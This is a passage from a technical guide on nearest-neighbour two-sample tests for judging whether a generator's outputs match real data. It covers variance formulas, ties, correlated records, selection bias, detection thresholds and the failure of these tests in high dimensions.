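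For k = 1 on a line, one can work out M by hand. Two adjacent points are each other's nearest neighbours if the gap between them is shorter than the gaps on either side. When the density is nearly constant, each of the three gaps is equally likely to be the shortest, so this happens for one gap in three. There are about as many gaps as points, and each such gap accounts for two points, so M = 2/3. With equal samples, σ² = 0.25 + 0.25 × 2/3 = 0.417. Schilling's table gives the variance for other cases:

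| Dimensions | Equal samples, k = 1 | Equal samples, k = 3 | One to three, k = 1 | One to three, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.417 | 0.445 | 0.258 | 0.274 |
| 2 | 0.405 | 0.439 | 0.257 | 0.275 |
| 5 | 0.389 | 0.430 | 0.257 | 0.278 |
| 10 | 0.380 | 0.425 | 0.257 | 0.282 |
| Infinite limit | 0.375 | 0.422 | 0.258 | 0.284 |

The variance changes so little with dimension that Schilling suggests using the infinite-dimensional value in every dimension. In that limit S = 1 and M = 1 − C(2k, k)/4ᵏ, where C(2k, k) is the number of ways to choose k objects from 2k.

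Schilling's iris test with k = 3 has 300 links, so the standard deviation of T is √(0.439/300) = 0.038. The observed T of 0.600 is therefore 2.75 standard deviations above chance, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.003. Treating the links as independent would reduce the variance term from 0.439 to 0.25 and put T 3.64 standard deviations above chance. At a nominal level of 5%, that test would reject about 11% of the time when the distributions are equal.

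### When the normal approximation is poor

Schilling's simulations suggest that the approximation works well in up to three dimensions with 50 to 100 pooled points, and adequately in up to ten dimensions with about 200. In higher dimensions, the points are sparser and more of them lie near the edge of the data. The limiting formula then overestimates how often neighbours are mutual and underestimates how often points share a neighbour. Schilling also advises caution with densities that have sharp edges, such as a uniform distribution on a cube.

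With samples of equal size, only the error in M matters. It makes the formula overstate the variance, so the test rejects too rarely. Schilling's simulations with 100 points per sample are consistent with this. In ten dimensions with k = 3, the test detected a shifted mean in 67 of 100 trials when it used the limiting variance and in 76 when it conditioned on the pooled sample.

When the samples differ in size, the error can go the other way because of hubs (points that are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others). With k = 5 and one real point for every three generated ones, if hubs raised S from 1 to 20, the true variance would be about four times what the limiting formula gives. A nominal 5% test would then reject about 20% of the time when the distributions are equal.

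A developer may have 10,000 images in an embedding with 2,048 coordinates. The infinite-dimensional formula does not cover this case, because it lets the sample grow first and the dimension afterwards. Henze's proof also requires a fixed limit on how many points can have the same neighbour. In *Limiting distributions of graph-based test statistics on sparse and dense graphs*, Zhu and Chen (2021) built the five-nearest-neighbour graph on normal data in 500 dimensions and found that the largest number of points with the same neighbour kept rising with the sample size.

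One repair is to calculate the variance from the numbers of mutual links and shared neighbours in the graph, using Kanekar's exact formulas. This corrects the variance but still assumes that T is normally distributed. Zhu and Chen proved that a normal limit holds under much weaker conditions on the graph than in earlier work. They also checked Chen and Friedman's variant of the edge-count test, which counts the links within each sample separately and has a chi-square limit. With 100 points per sample and four kinds of data, this variant rejected equal distributions close to 5% of the time.

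They then built artificial graphs designed to break the approximation. In one with 2,000 points, the chi-square curve began to fail when a single point had about 45 links. In the failures they plotted, extreme values seemed to be rarer than the curve predicts, so the test would still control its false positives. But they tried only a few kinds of graph and have no proof that this holds generally.

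The permutation test avoids these questions because it needs no formula for the variance and no assumption about the shape of the distribution. With 20,000 points, k = 10 and 999 shuffles, recounting the links takes about 200 million steps, which is less work than comparing all pairs of points to find the neighbours. The normal approximation is mainly useful for very small p-values, since a permutation test needs about a million shuffles to reach a p-value of one in a million. But the approximation is least reliable that far out in the tail, so any result that matters is worth checking with a permutation test.

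### The exact distribution of the cross-match

The cross-match test needs no shuffles or approximation, because its null distribution is the same for all data and has an exact formula. *On the Consistency of the Crossmatch Test* (2015) notes that this distribution coincides with the permutation distribution, so the formula gives the same result as an exhaustive set of shuffles.

In small samples, an exact formula can give a very different p-value from the normal approximation. In Rosenbaum's brain scan data, the number of mixed pairs has mean 4.76 and standard deviation 1.55 under the null hypothesis. Only one mixed pair was observed, which is 2.4 standard deviations below the mean, so the uncorrected normal approximation gives p = 0.007 instead of the exact 0.026.

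The exact test is slightly conservative, because the count can take only a few values and no cut-off gives a rejection rate of exactly 5%. Rosenbaum reports that the nominal 5% test rejects equal distributions 1.9% of the time with 18 points per sample and 3.7% with 50. Ruth Heller's R function *crossmatchtest* returns the exact p-value only for fewer than 340 observations, probably because the factorials become too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. For larger samples it gives a normal approximation. Working with logarithms of the factorials would avoid the limit.

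### How fast k may grow

Schilling's theorem assumes k stays fixed as the samples grow, but testers often want a larger k because it tends to raise power. Kanekar proved that, given the positions of the points, the number of links from one sample to the other is approximately normal as long as k grows more slowly than N.

In October 2026, Athreya, Bhattacharya and colleagues, in *Third and Fourth Moment Phenomena for Monochromatic Edges*, studied the number of links between points from the same sample, in a graph that counts each mutual link once. They found that if the two samples make up unequal shares of the pooled sample, even in the limit, the standardised count is approximately normal however fast k, the number of neighbours, grows. If the sample sizes are equal, normality holds when k is fixed or when it grows but becomes negligible relative to the sample size.

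The restriction for equal samples is necessary in general. Suppose k is so large that every point is linked to every other (the complete graph), and a fair coin decides each label. With 100 points, 50 real ones give 50 × 50 = 2,500 links between the samples, while 40 or 60 real ones give 2,400. The count is at most 2,500 and falls as the split moves away from equal in either direction. Its distribution is a reversed chi-square curve, with a peak at the maximum and a long lower tail. A test that treated the count as normal would reject about 7% of the time at the 5% level and about 2% at the 0.1% level.

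If each label is real with probability 1/4, the count is 1,600 for 20 real points, 1,875 for 25 and 2,100 for 30. The count is now almost linear in the number of real points, so its distribution is close to normal.

In this example the sample sizes are random. Athreya and colleagues work in a similar setting, called Poissonized, in which each sample size is drawn from a Poisson distribution. Bhattacharya (2015), in *Two-Sample Tests Based on Geometric Graphs*, explains that this simplifies the calculations because the numbers of points in separate regions become independent. Kanekar uses the same setting and expects his results to carry over to fixed sample sizes, but has no proof for growing k. Zhu and Chen's theorems cover fixed sizes.

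The difference matters in practice because a developer's sample size is fixed, as when they generate exactly 10,000 images. With fixed sizes, the complete graph always has n₁n₂ links between the samples, so every shuffle gives the same count and the permutation p-value is always 1. Testers with unequal samples of fixed size should not use a Poissonized variance formula, because it includes variation in the sample sizes that the data do not have, which makes the test reject too rarely.

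### Correlated records

None of these methods corrects for dependence within a sample. Suppose the real sample contains two medical records from each of 500 patients, and the generated sample contains 1,000 independent records with exactly the right distribution. If a patient's two records are closer to each other than to anything else, every real record has a real nearest neighbour. The possible neighbours of a generated record are 999 other generated records and real records from only 500 distinct patients, so its nearest neighbour is generated about two times in three. T is then about 0.83 instead of 0.50, more than 20 standard deviations too high, and the test rejects a perfect generator. Consecutive video frames in one sample have the same effect.

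The simplest way to avoid dependence within the sample is to keep one record per patient or one frame per clip. Shuffling labels by patient works only if the generated data come in groups of the same kind, because two records from one patient are not exchangeable with two unrelated records. For a video generator, comparing whole clips is better, using one distance between each pair of clips.

Correlation between the samples has the opposite effect. If a program makes each generated image by altering a real image from the test sample, the generated image's nearest neighbour will often be the original. T then falls below its chance value, and the generator will pass a test that rejects only for large T. The test needs real images that the generator did not use as inputs. A value of T far below chance is a good reason to look for this kind of correlation.

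### Ties and duplicates

The theory assumes that no two distances are equal, but tables with rounded ages or categories have many ties, and so do the iris measurements, which are in tenths of a centimetre. Schilling breaks ties by ranking the tied points at random, which does not affect the level of the test. The result can still depend heavily on how the ties are broken. Zhang and Chen (2017), in *Graph-based two-sample tests for data with repeated observations*, compared weekday and weekend phone calls within a group of people, using one network for each of 330 days. They built four equally good graphs on the same data, and one version of the edge-count test gave p-values of 0.004, 0.025, 0.396 and 0.871 on the four graphs.

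A tester who tries several of these graphs and keeps the smallest p-value will reject too often. Zhang and Chen instead average the link counts over all the equally good graphs, or merge the graphs into one. They derive formulas for both because listing the graphs is rarely practical. In their illustration, 12 observations with five distinct values give 2,239,488 graphs.

Software can also break ties by row order. If the real rows come first, the graph depends on the labels, and the test can reject too often or too rarely, depending on the sample sizes. Rosenbaum's remedy is to randomly order the observations before building the graph.

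The right way to handle duplicates depends on where they came from. If a generator keeps producing the same image, the test should count that as a fault. If a web crawler saved the same photograph twice, the copies will be each other's nearest neighbours and the test will reject too often, so the tester should remove them beforehand. A generator can also fail just because it produces an age of 34.27 when the real table has whole years, so the tester should round both samples in the same way.

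### Filtered and hand-picked outputs

If developers keep only their generator's best outputs, the test evaluates the generator and the selection together. Keeping the images that a classifier rates as most realistic usually makes the generator look better than it is. But a strict filter can remove the variety that real data have, and the test may then reject a generator whose unfiltered output would pass. If users will receive filtered outputs, the tester should apply the same filter, with its settings fixed in advance. Otherwise the tester should use the first outputs the generator produces.

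Selection distorts the test most when it uses the real test sample. For example, keeping only the generated image closest to a real test image from every ten creates extra links between the samples, so T falls and the test passes generators that it should reject. Testing against a new real sample that played no part in the selection fixes this.

### Choosing k or the embedding after seeing the data

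Choosing the k with the smallest p-value makes the test reject too often, but a developer who wants the generator to pass may report the largest p-value instead, which makes it reject too rarely. The best k depends on how the samples differ, so Zhu and Chen suggest trying a few representative values and correcting for the search. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of values tried. If three values of k give p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.20, the corrected p-value is 0.03.

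The correction is valid however the tests depend on one another, but it is cautious here because the graphs overlap. A permutation test can account for the overlap:

1. For each k, subtract the expected value of T and divide by its standard deviation.
2. Record the largest of these standardised values.
3. Repeat both steps for every shuffle of the labels, and compare the true maximum with the shuffled ones.

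Trying several embeddings calls for the same correction. Training the embedding on the test data causes a different problem. If a network learned to separate these particular real and generated images, the distances already depend on the labels, and the test will reject too often when P = Q. Training the network on one half of the data and testing on the other avoids this. The same precaution applies to a network trained only on the real test images, since it may represent them differently from images it has never seen.

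### Testing many generators

A laboratory that tests 20 perfect generators at the 5% level will falsely reject one on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false rejection would be 64%. In practice the generators are usually compared with the same real sample, so an unusual real sample can make many of them fail together. The Bonferroni correction is valid despite this dependence, with a threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025 for each generator. A permutation test needs at least 399 shuffles to reach a p-value that small.

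A single test of all the samples avoids the correction. *Distribution-Free Multisample Test Based on Optimal Matching* (2019) extends Rosenbaum's pairing to several samples and keeps the exact null distribution. A rejection shows only that the samples do not all share one distribution, so the laboratory needs further tests to find out which generators differ.

Testing many generators to find one that passes increases the chance of a false pass. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model, all of them flawed, and each test has a 90% chance of detecting the flaw. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 88%. A Bonferroni correction makes this worse, because its stricter threshold lets more flawed versions through. The developer should test the chosen version again on new real and generated samples.

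## What the statistics estimate and how small a difference they detect

When the two distributions differ, T converges to a value above its chance value as the samples grow. The size of this gap determines how much data the test needs. In the theory, the dimension d is fixed while the pooled sample grows, so every point's neighbours eventually lie very close to it.

### The limit of T

Let f be the density of the real data and g that of the generated data, and let λ₁ and λ₂ again be their shares of the pooled sample. Near a position x, real and generated points occur in the ratio λ₁f(x) to λ₂g(x). A pooled point at x is therefore real with probability

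r(x) = λ₁f(x) / (λ₁f(x) + λ₂g(x))

In a large sample, the point's neighbour lies so close that r is practically the same there. The two labels behave like independent draws with the same probability r, so they differ with probability 2r(1 − r). Averaging this over the pooled sample, whose density is λ₁f + λ₂g, gives the share of links that join the two samples. T is what remains:

T → 1 − 2λ₁λ₂ ∫ f(x)g(x) / (λ₁f(x) + λ₂g(x)) dx

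Schilling derived this limit in 1986. It does not depend on k, because the argument is the same for the nearest neighbour and the tenth nearest. Kanekar proved that the limit is the same when k grows, provided k grows more slowly than N.

The limit is the Henze-Penrose dissimilarity, named after the two statisticians who found it for the spanning tree. The share of tree links with matching labels and the share of unmixed pairs in the cross-match tend to the same number, so in large samples all three statistics estimate one quantity and differ only in their noise. Kanekar, however, uses the name for λ₁λ₂ times the integral, which falls as the distributions move apart.

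The limit exceeds the chance value whenever the densities differ. Averaged over the pooled sample, r always equals λ₁, and a little algebra turns the limit into

λ₁² + λ₂² + 2 Var(r)

where Var(r) is the variance of r(x) across the pooled sample. The first two terms are the chance value. If f = g, then r equals λ₁ everywhere and the variance is zero. If the densities differ on a region that holds any probability, r varies and the limit is higher. In other words, T measures how much a point's position reveals about its label.

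The gap between the limit and the chance value stays fixed as N grows, while the noise in T shrinks like 1/√N, so the test is consistent. Bhattacharya proved consistency for a broad class of graphs in which adding distant points does not change a point's links.

### From the limit to a sample size

Suppose the real data are uniform on [0, 1], the generated data are uniform on [0.5, 1.5], and the samples have equal sizes. Half of the pooled points lie in the overlap, where a neighbour has the same label half the time. The other half lie where only one sample has points, so their neighbours always have the same label. The limit of T is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, compared with 0.5 if the distributions were identical.

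A more realistic fault is a dropped mode. Suppose that 10% of the real data form a separate cluster, such as one rare kind of image, and the generator never produces it but gets everything else right. Outside that cluster, the real density is 0.9 times the generated one, so the integral is 0.9/0.95 = 0.947 and the limit of T is 1 − 0.947/2 = 0.526, only 0.026 above the 0.5 expected when the distributions match.

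For a one-sided test at the 5% level to have 80% power, the gap must be about 2.49 standard deviations of T (1.645 for the level plus 0.84 for the power). With k = 1 and a null variance of about 0.40, this requires N ≈ 2.49² × 0.40 / 0.0263², or about 3,600 pooled points. The table applies the same calculation to other differences.

| Difference, with equal samples and k = 1 | Limit of T | Pooled points for 80% power |
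|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1] and on [0.5, 1.5] | 0.750 | 40 |
| Generator drops a mode with 10% of the data | 0.526 | 3,600 |
| Generator gives that mode 5% instead of 10% | 0.5045 | 120,000 |
| Generator drops a mode with 1% of the data | 0.5025 | 390,000 |

The first figure is rough because the normal approximation is poor with 40 points. The others show how weak the signal can be. Someone who knew where the 10% mode was could count the real and generated points in it and compare the counts with Fisher's exact test. That test has 80% power with 66 real and 66 generated points, so it takes about 130 points instead of 3,600. The neighbour test needs more points because it doesn't use the mode's location.

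### More neighbours and unequal samples

Using more neighbours reduces the sample size needed. The limit of T is the same for every k, but T averages Nk links, and Schilling's variance term rises only from about 0.40 at k = 1 to 0.50 for very large k. The standard deviation of T therefore falls roughly like 1/√(Nk). With k = 10, about 400 to 450 pooled points are enough to detect the dropped 10% mode.

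The gain lasts only while neighbourhoods stay small. With 425 pooled points, the missing mode holds about 21 real ones, so a point's ten nearest neighbours can all lie inside it. With k = 50, most of its neighbours would lie outside the mode, and the excess of matches would shrink. Kanekar recommends keeping k below about N/30, because the normal approximation deteriorates beyond that.

Unequal samples also change the signal. Suppose a developer has 1,000 real images and can generate either 1,000 or 9,000. The limit of T and Schilling's variance formula give the following results for k = 1:

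- If the generator drops the 10% mode, T lies 1.9 standard deviations above chance with 1,000 generated images and 5.1 with 9,000.
- If the generator instead puts 10% of its output in a false mode that real data never occupy, the gap is 1.9 standard deviations with 1,000 images and only 0.6 with 9,000.
- If the two densities differ slightly everywhere, the extra 8,000 images cut the gap, measured in standard deviations, by almost half.

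In the last two cases, generating more images makes the test less sensitive, because most links then match by chance and a small further rise in matches is hard to detect.

### How fast the difference may shrink

Consistency can't be used to rank tests that are all consistent, so statisticians let the difference between the distributions shrink as the samples grow and ask how fast it can shrink before a test loses its power. This rate is the detection threshold. If the difference shrinks more slowly than the threshold, the power tends to 1. If it shrinks faster, the power tends to the significance level α, which is no better than rejecting at random with probability α.

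For a parametric test, which looks for a change in a known parameter such as an average, the smallest detectable difference is of order N^(-1/2). The neighbour test is less sensitive because the gap in T depends on Var(r). If the densities differ by a small relative amount ε, then r varies by an amount proportional to ε, so Var(r) and the gap in T are proportional to ε². The noise in T is of order N^(-1/2), so the smallest detectable ε is of order N^(-1/4).

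If the real data are normal and the generated data follow the same distribution shifted by Δ standard deviations in one direction, T rises by about Δ²/8 when the sample sizes are equal. With k = 1 and 10,000 pooled points, the neighbour test has 80% power for a shift of 0.35 standard deviations. A test on the mean in that direction has the same power for a shift of 0.05. With a million points, the detectable shifts are 0.11 and 0.005. Halving the detectable shift takes 16 times as much data for the neighbour test and 4 times as much for the test on the mean.

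Schilling noted in 1986 that his test has no power against differences that shrink faster than N^(-1/4). Bhattacharya derived the detection threshold for smooth families of densities on a bounded, convex region. With k fixed, the threshold is N^(-1/4) in up to eight dimensions. From nine dimensions on, it lies between N^(-(1/2 − 2/d)) and N^(-2/d), depending on how the distributions differ.

### Why the answer changes at nine dimensions

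Bhattacharya's theorem is about the one-way count of links from real points to generated neighbours. The test rejects when this count is too low. The simple argument above assumes that r is the same at a point and at its neighbour, but in a finite sample the two are a distance of order N^(-1/d) apart. The curvature of the densities over that distance changes the expected count by an amount of order ε × N^(-2/d).

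The expected count therefore contains two effects. One is proportional to ε² and always reduces the number of links between the samples. The other, the curvature effect, is proportional to ε × N^(-2/d) and can have either sign. At ε = N^(-1/4), the two are equally large when d = 8, because N^(-2/d) then equals N^(-1/4). In lower dimensions, the ε² effect is larger at this ε. In higher dimensions, neighbours are so far away that the curvature effect is larger for small differences.

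If the curvature effect reduces the count, it lets the test detect smaller differences, down to N^(-(1/2 − 2/d)). If it increases the count, there are more links between the samples than chance would give. The test's power then falls to zero, and it is less likely to reject equality when the distributions differ than when they are equal. It regains power only when the difference is large enough for the ε² effect to outweigh the curvature effect, at N^(-2/d).

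Bhattacharya's example is a pair of normal distributions with the same centre and slightly different spreads. In many dimensions, most of a normal sample lies in a shell at some distance from the centre, and the nearest neighbours of points on a wider shell tend to lie further in. If the generator's output is too wide, the real points lie further in, so they have few generated neighbours and the one-way test detects the fault. Extra dimensions help in this case, because the exponent 1/2 − 2/d rises from 0.30 in ten dimensions to 0.48 in a hundred, close to the parametric 0.50. If the generator's output is too narrow, the real points lie further out and a disproportionate share of their neighbours are generated. The one-way test then misses the fault until the difference exceeds a threshold of N^(-0.2) in ten dimensions and N^(-0.02) in a hundred.

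A shift in the mean has no such asymmetry. For normal distributions, the curvature effect is zero, and Bhattacharya expects the detection threshold to remain N^(-1/4) in every dimension.

T behaves differently from the one-way count because it uses links in both directions. If the generator is too narrow, real and generated points both gain generated neighbours, and these two changes push T in opposite directions. Bhattacharya's formula for the two-way count multiplies the curvature effect by λ₁ − λ₂, so this effect vanishes when the samples are the same size. Symmetry implies this too, since swapping the samples leaves T unchanged and the sign of a small difference therefore cannot matter. Only the ε² effect then remains, which suggests a threshold of N^(-1/4) for T in every dimension.

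The curvature effect returns when the samples are unequal in size. It raises T when the narrower sample is larger and lowers T when the wider sample is larger. If a developer generates far more points than there are real ones, the test will therefore detect a generator with too little variety more easily than one with too much.

### Letting k grow, and testing both sides

In the July 2026 revision of his paper, Kanekar extends these results to a k that grows with the sample, k = N^γ with γ between 0 and 1/4. He also uses the one-way count. The critical dimension, up to which the threshold is N^(-1/4), becomes 8(1 − γ) rounded down, which is 7 for γ = 0.1 and 6 for γ = 0.2. It falls because a larger k means more distant neighbours, which strengthens the curvature effect.

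Above the critical dimension, the one-sided test's threshold is either N^(-1/2 + 2(1−γ)/d) or N^(-2(1−γ)/d), depending on the direction of the difference. Using more neighbours (a larger γ) lowers the first threshold, which is already the smaller one, but raises the second, so it does not always improve the test.

Kanekar proposes rejecting when the count is unusually high as well as when it is unusually low, because an excess of links between the samples is also evidence that they differ. The two-sided test has the threshold N^(-1/2 + 2(1−γ)/d) in either direction. This threshold shrinks as k grows. In 25 dimensions, it falls from N^(-0.42) with k fixed to N^(-0.436) with γ = 0.2. Kanekar's simulations in 25 dimensions agree with the theory. When the variances had shrunk, the one-sided test almost never rejected, while the two-sided test did reject.

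The two-sided test splits the 5% between two tails, so when the difference does raise T, it needs about 27% more data than the one-sided test. Detecting the dropped 10% mode with k = 1 would take about 4,500 points instead of 3,600. The two-sided test can also miss a difference if the curvature effect increases the count and the ε² effect reduces it, because they cancel at one size of difference and the count then looks like chance. Kanekar's theorem excludes this case. It also does not settle the case in which the curvature effect is zero to first order, as when a generator gets each variance right but the correlations wrong. In his simulations with positive correlations, the one-sided test still had almost no power and the two-sided test did well.

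Below the critical dimension, Kanekar's threshold stays at N^(-1/4) however fast k grows within his range, because his sample sizes are random and the count fluctuates with them by an amount that extra neighbours cannot average out. For T with fixed, equal samples, comparing the gap ε² with noise of order 1/√(Nk) suggests a threshold of (Nk)^(-1/4) as long as the neighbourhoods stay small. A larger k would then reduce the required sample, as it did for the dropped mode, where k = 10 cut it by a factor of eight. Schilling expected a gain of this kind and left the best growth rate for k as an open problem.

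### What no test can do

The thresholds so far describe particular tests. The minimax rate describes the best that any test can do against the hardest difference of a given size. Arias-Castro, Pelletier and Saligrama (2016), in *Remember the Curse of Dimensionality*, derived it for densities on the unit cube with smoothness β, which is roughly the number of derivatives the densities have. They measure the difference between f and g by the square root of ∫(f − g)². If this is smaller than a constant times

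n^(-2β/(4β + d))

where n is the size of the smaller sample, then for every test the worst-case probabilities of the two types of error add up to at least 1/2.

The proof starts from a uniform density and divides the cube into small cells. In each cell, a fair coin flip decides whether to add or subtract a small ripple. Because the coin is fair, a single point in a cell gives no evidence of a ripple, so the test must rely on cells with two or more points, which are few when there are many cells. Smaller cells make the ripples harder to detect, but the smoothness condition then requires the ripples to be lower. The rate comes from the cell size that balances these two effects.

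A histogram test achieves this rate. It divides each axis into about n^(2/(4β + d)) intervals and adds up the squared differences between the two samples' counts. The right number of intervals depends on β, which is unknown in practice, so Arias-Castro and colleagues run the test with 2, 4, 8 and more intervals per axis and correct for the multiple tests. This increases the smallest detectable difference by a factor of only about √(log n).

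For densities with two derivatives, halving the smallest detectable difference takes about 6 times as much data in two dimensions, 23 times in ten and 134 million times in a hundred.

| Test, in ten dimensions | Detectable difference | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric test of the right parameter | N^(-0.50) | 4 times |
| One-way count, generator too wide | N^(-0.30) | 10 times |
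| T with equal samples, k fixed | N^(-0.25) | 16 times |
| Best test, hardest difference, β = 2 | N^(-0.22) | 23 times |
| One-way count, generator too narrow | N^(-0.20) | 32 times |
| Best test, hardest difference, β = 1 | N^(-0.14) | 128 times |

The rows describe different problems, so they don't show that T beats the best possible test. A detection threshold assumes one kind of difference, such as a shift to the right, and makes it smaller as N grows. In the minimax problem, the difference can also change shape with N, for example by becoming ever finer ripples. Arias-Castro and colleagues argue that the first approach makes little sense when neither distribution is known, since there is no reason for the difference to keep its shape as the samples grow. They also argue that it obscures how much harder detection becomes in high dimensions. Both results are useful to a developer with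 one generator and one sample size. The threshold applies to familiar faults, and the minimax rate shows that passing a test is weak evidence that the fine detail is right.

In low dimensions, when d is less than 4β, a well-tuned histogram test detects smaller differences than T with a fixed k, because the minimax rate is faster than N^(-1/4). In two dimensions with two derivatives, the histogram test reaches N^(-0.4). With a fixed k, T uses only the immediate surroundings of each point, whereas a larger k would let it exploit the smoothness of the densities over larger regions. Arias-Castro and colleagues noted in 2016 that the minimax performance of the graph-based tests was unknown.

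The Carnegie Mellon University notes also warn against treating the accuracy of a kernel statistic as evidence of the test's power in high dimensions. The statistic approaches its limit at the rate 1/√N in any dimension, but that limit may differ very little between two quite different distributions.

Testing high-dimensional data can be easier than the number of coordinates suggests. Arias-Castro and colleagues show that if both distributions lie on the same surface of dimension d₀, as may be roughly true of images, d₀ replaces d in the rate. They do not treat distributions that lie on different surfaces, such as when a generator's output is slightly off the surface of real images. In that case, T tends to 1, but only when the samples are dense enough that neighbours are closer together than the two surfaces are.

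### Weights for a chosen direction

A tester who suspects a particular fault can recover most of the lost power. Schilling's location-weighted statistic multiplies each point's number of matching neighbours by a weight that depends on where the point is:

V = (1/(Nk)) Σ w(x) · (number of the k neighbours with the same label)

When the two samples are the same size, the best weight for a real point is proportional to the rate at which the log density changes with the suspected parameter. A generated point at the same place gets the same weight with the opposite sign. If the suspected fault is a shift of a normal distribution to the left or right, the weight w(x) is the point's horizontal position relative to the centre.

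These weights remove the squaring that makes T weak. Where real points are slightly too common, they match more often and generated points match less often. In T these changes cancel, leaving only a term of order ε². V gives the two samples opposite signs, so the changes add and V moves in proportion to ε. Its detection threshold is therefore N^(-1/2), the parametric rate.

Schilling compared V with the likelihood ratio test, the most powerful test when the densities and the direction of the difference are known. When the two samples are the same size, the efficiency of V ranges from 0.80 with k = 1 in the infinite-dimensional limit to 0.96 with k = 3 in one or two dimensions. An efficiency of 0.80 means that V needs 25% more data than the likelihood ratio test for the same power.

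But V's power here comes from the weights, and the neighbour counts only add noise. Schilling points out that if every neighbour counted as a match, V would be virtually the same as the likelihood ratio test. In the example of the shift, it would reduce to a comparison of the two averages. V also loses the main advantages of T. Its null distribution depends on the data, so calibrating it takes a permutation test, and its power may be quite low against differences that the tester did not expect.

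Schilling therefore suggests running both tests and rejecting if either T or V is significant at level α/2. The combined test keeps its level, detects the suspected fault at the parametric rate, and is still consistent against everything else. In his simulations, it was not much weaker than V alone. A developer could replace V with any simple test of the suspected fault, such as a comparison of averages or a count of images in a mode that earlier versions of the generator had dropped.

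## What happens when the dimension is large

The limit of T in the previous section relies on each point's neighbours being so close that the densities barely change between them. A few thousand images with 3,072 coordinates each are far too sparse for that. Another body of theory therefore keeps the sample size fixed and lets the number of dimensions d grow. In this setting, T can stay at its chance value even when the distributions differ so much that a single point is enough to tell which one it came from.

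### Distance concentration

Suppose that every coordinate of a real point is independent of the others, with mean a and variance σ₁², and that the generated points have mean b and variance σ₂² in every coordinate. The squared distance between two points is a sum of d squared differences, one per coordinate. For two real points, the difference in a coordinate has mean zero and variance 2σ₁², so its average square is 2σ₁². For a real and a generated point, the difference has mean a − b and variance σ₁² + σ₂², and its average square is the variance plus the squared mean. By the law of large numbers, the squared distance divided by d therefore approaches

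- 2σ₁² for two real points,
- 2σ₂² for two generated points,
- σ₁² + σ₂² + (a − b)² for one of each.

As the dimension d grows, the distances between points vary less relative to their mean, which is called distance concentration. For normal data, the standard deviation of the squared distance between two points from the same distribution is √(2/d) times its mean. This is 100% of the mean in two dimensions and 2.6% in 3,072 dimensions.

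Biswas and Ghosh, in *A Nonparametric Two-Sample Test Applicable to High Dimensional Data*, derive the same limits without requiring independent coordinates, provided the coordinates have bounded fourth moments and most pairs are only weakly related. They also describe how the points are arranged after dividing by √d. The real points sit at the corners of a regular simplex (the counterpart of an equilateral triangle in higher dimensions), the generated points sit at the corners of another, and every real point is the same distance from every generated point. If the distributions are equal, all N points are about equally far apart, and small random variations determine each point's nearest neighbour.

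### A large difference that the test misses

The Carnegie Mellon University notes give an example with normal data. The real points have mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate, and the generated points have mean 0.2 and variance 1.2. The limits of the squared distance divided by the dimension are 2 for two real points, 1 + 1.2 + 0.04 = 2.24 for one of each, and 2.4 for two generated points. The nearest neighbour of any point, real or generated, is therefore a real point, so every real point matches its nearest neighbour and no generated point does. With samples of equal size, T is 1/2, its chance value, and the test does not reject.

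These distributions are very different. With 3,072 coordinates, the average of a point's coordinates has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.018 for real points, and mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.020 for generated points. That average alone is enough to label single points as real or generated almost without error.

The failure occurs whenever the squared shift (a − b)² is smaller than the difference between the variances, here 0.04 against 0.2. With a shift of 0.5 per coordinate, the limit for mixed pairs would be 2.45, larger than the other two limits. All points would then have neighbours only from their own sample, and T would tend to 1.

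Chen and Friedman found the same pattern with 1,000 points per sample in 100 dimensions. When two normal distributions differed only by a mean shift of length 1, the spanning-tree test usually detected the difference. When the second distribution also had a standard deviation 1.1 times as large, the test usually did not, although the distributions now differed more. In a typical run, the tree had 979 links between the samples, close to the 1,000 expected by chance. It had 991 links within the tighter sample and only 29 within the wider one.

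These tests are still consistent, because consistency concerns a fixed dimension and a growing sample. With enough points, the wider sample fills its own region. To gauge how many that takes, Chen and Friedman estimated how many points fit on the surface of a unit ball with no two closer than 1. Each point is then at least as close to the centre of the ball as to any of the others. About 10¹⁰ points fit in 30 dimensions and about 10²⁰ in 65.

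### Too little variety and too much noise

If a generator's outputs are too uniform, the generated sample is tighter than the real one, and both real and generated images have generated nearest neighbours. If its outputs are too noisy, the real sample is tighter, and every generated image has a real nearest neighbour. A developer who inspects those neighbours could mistake the noise for realism.

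When the samples are unequal in size, T tends to the tighter sample's share of the pooled sample. With 1,000 real and 9,000 generated points, the chance value of T is 0.82. A generator that is too uniform pushes T towards 0.90, and the test rejects it. One that is too noisy pushes T towards 0.10, and a test that rejects only for large T misses it. Biswas and Ghosh prove that if the wider sample outnumbers the tighter one by more than about 10%, the power of a 5% test falls to zero as the dimension grows.

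The test can also lose all its power when the two samples are the same size. In their simulations, Biswas and Ghosh drew 20 points per sample in up to 500 dimensions. The neighbour test worked well for a mean shift of 0.3 per coordinate. It did poorly when the variance was 1.3 instead of 1, and its power dropped to zero for a shift of 0.2 combined with a variance of 1.2.

Averaging all the distances, as energy-distance tests do, helps less than one might expect because differences in variance nearly cancel. With variances 1 and 1.3 and equal means, the distances divided by √d tend to 1.414 within the tighter sample, 1.517 between the samples and 1.612 within the wider one. The energy statistic subtracts each within-sample distance from the between-sample distance and adds the two differences, 0.102 and −0.096, which leaves about 0.006. Biswas and Ghosh square the differences before adding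 them, so they cannot cancel, and the power of their test rose to 1 in all three simulations.

### Counting each sample separately

The same remedy works for neighbour counts. Let T₁ be the share of links starting at real points that lead to real points, and T₂ the corresponding share for generated points. In the example from the notes, T₁ = 1 and T₂ = 0, and only their average looks like chance. Mondal, Biswas and Ghosh (2015), in *On high dimensional two-sample tests based on nearest neighbors*, subtract the chance values μ₁ = (n₁ − 1)/(N − 1) and μ₂ = (n₂ − 1)/(N − 1) and use

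U = (T₁ − μ₁)² + (T₂ − μ₂)²

or the same sum with absolute values. In the example U is 0.5, while under equal distributions it is close to zero. According to the review *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), Mondal and colleagues prove consistency both when the dimension grows with the sample fixed and when the sample grows with the dimension fixed. They also give conditions under which the test fails in high dimensions. They used k = 3 throughout and left the best choice open.

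But U has less power against mean shifts, which raise both T₁ and T₂ a little. The Carnegie Mellon University notes therefore suggest using the larger of T and U. The two must first be on a common scale, and the permutation test has to repeat the choice between them in each permutation.

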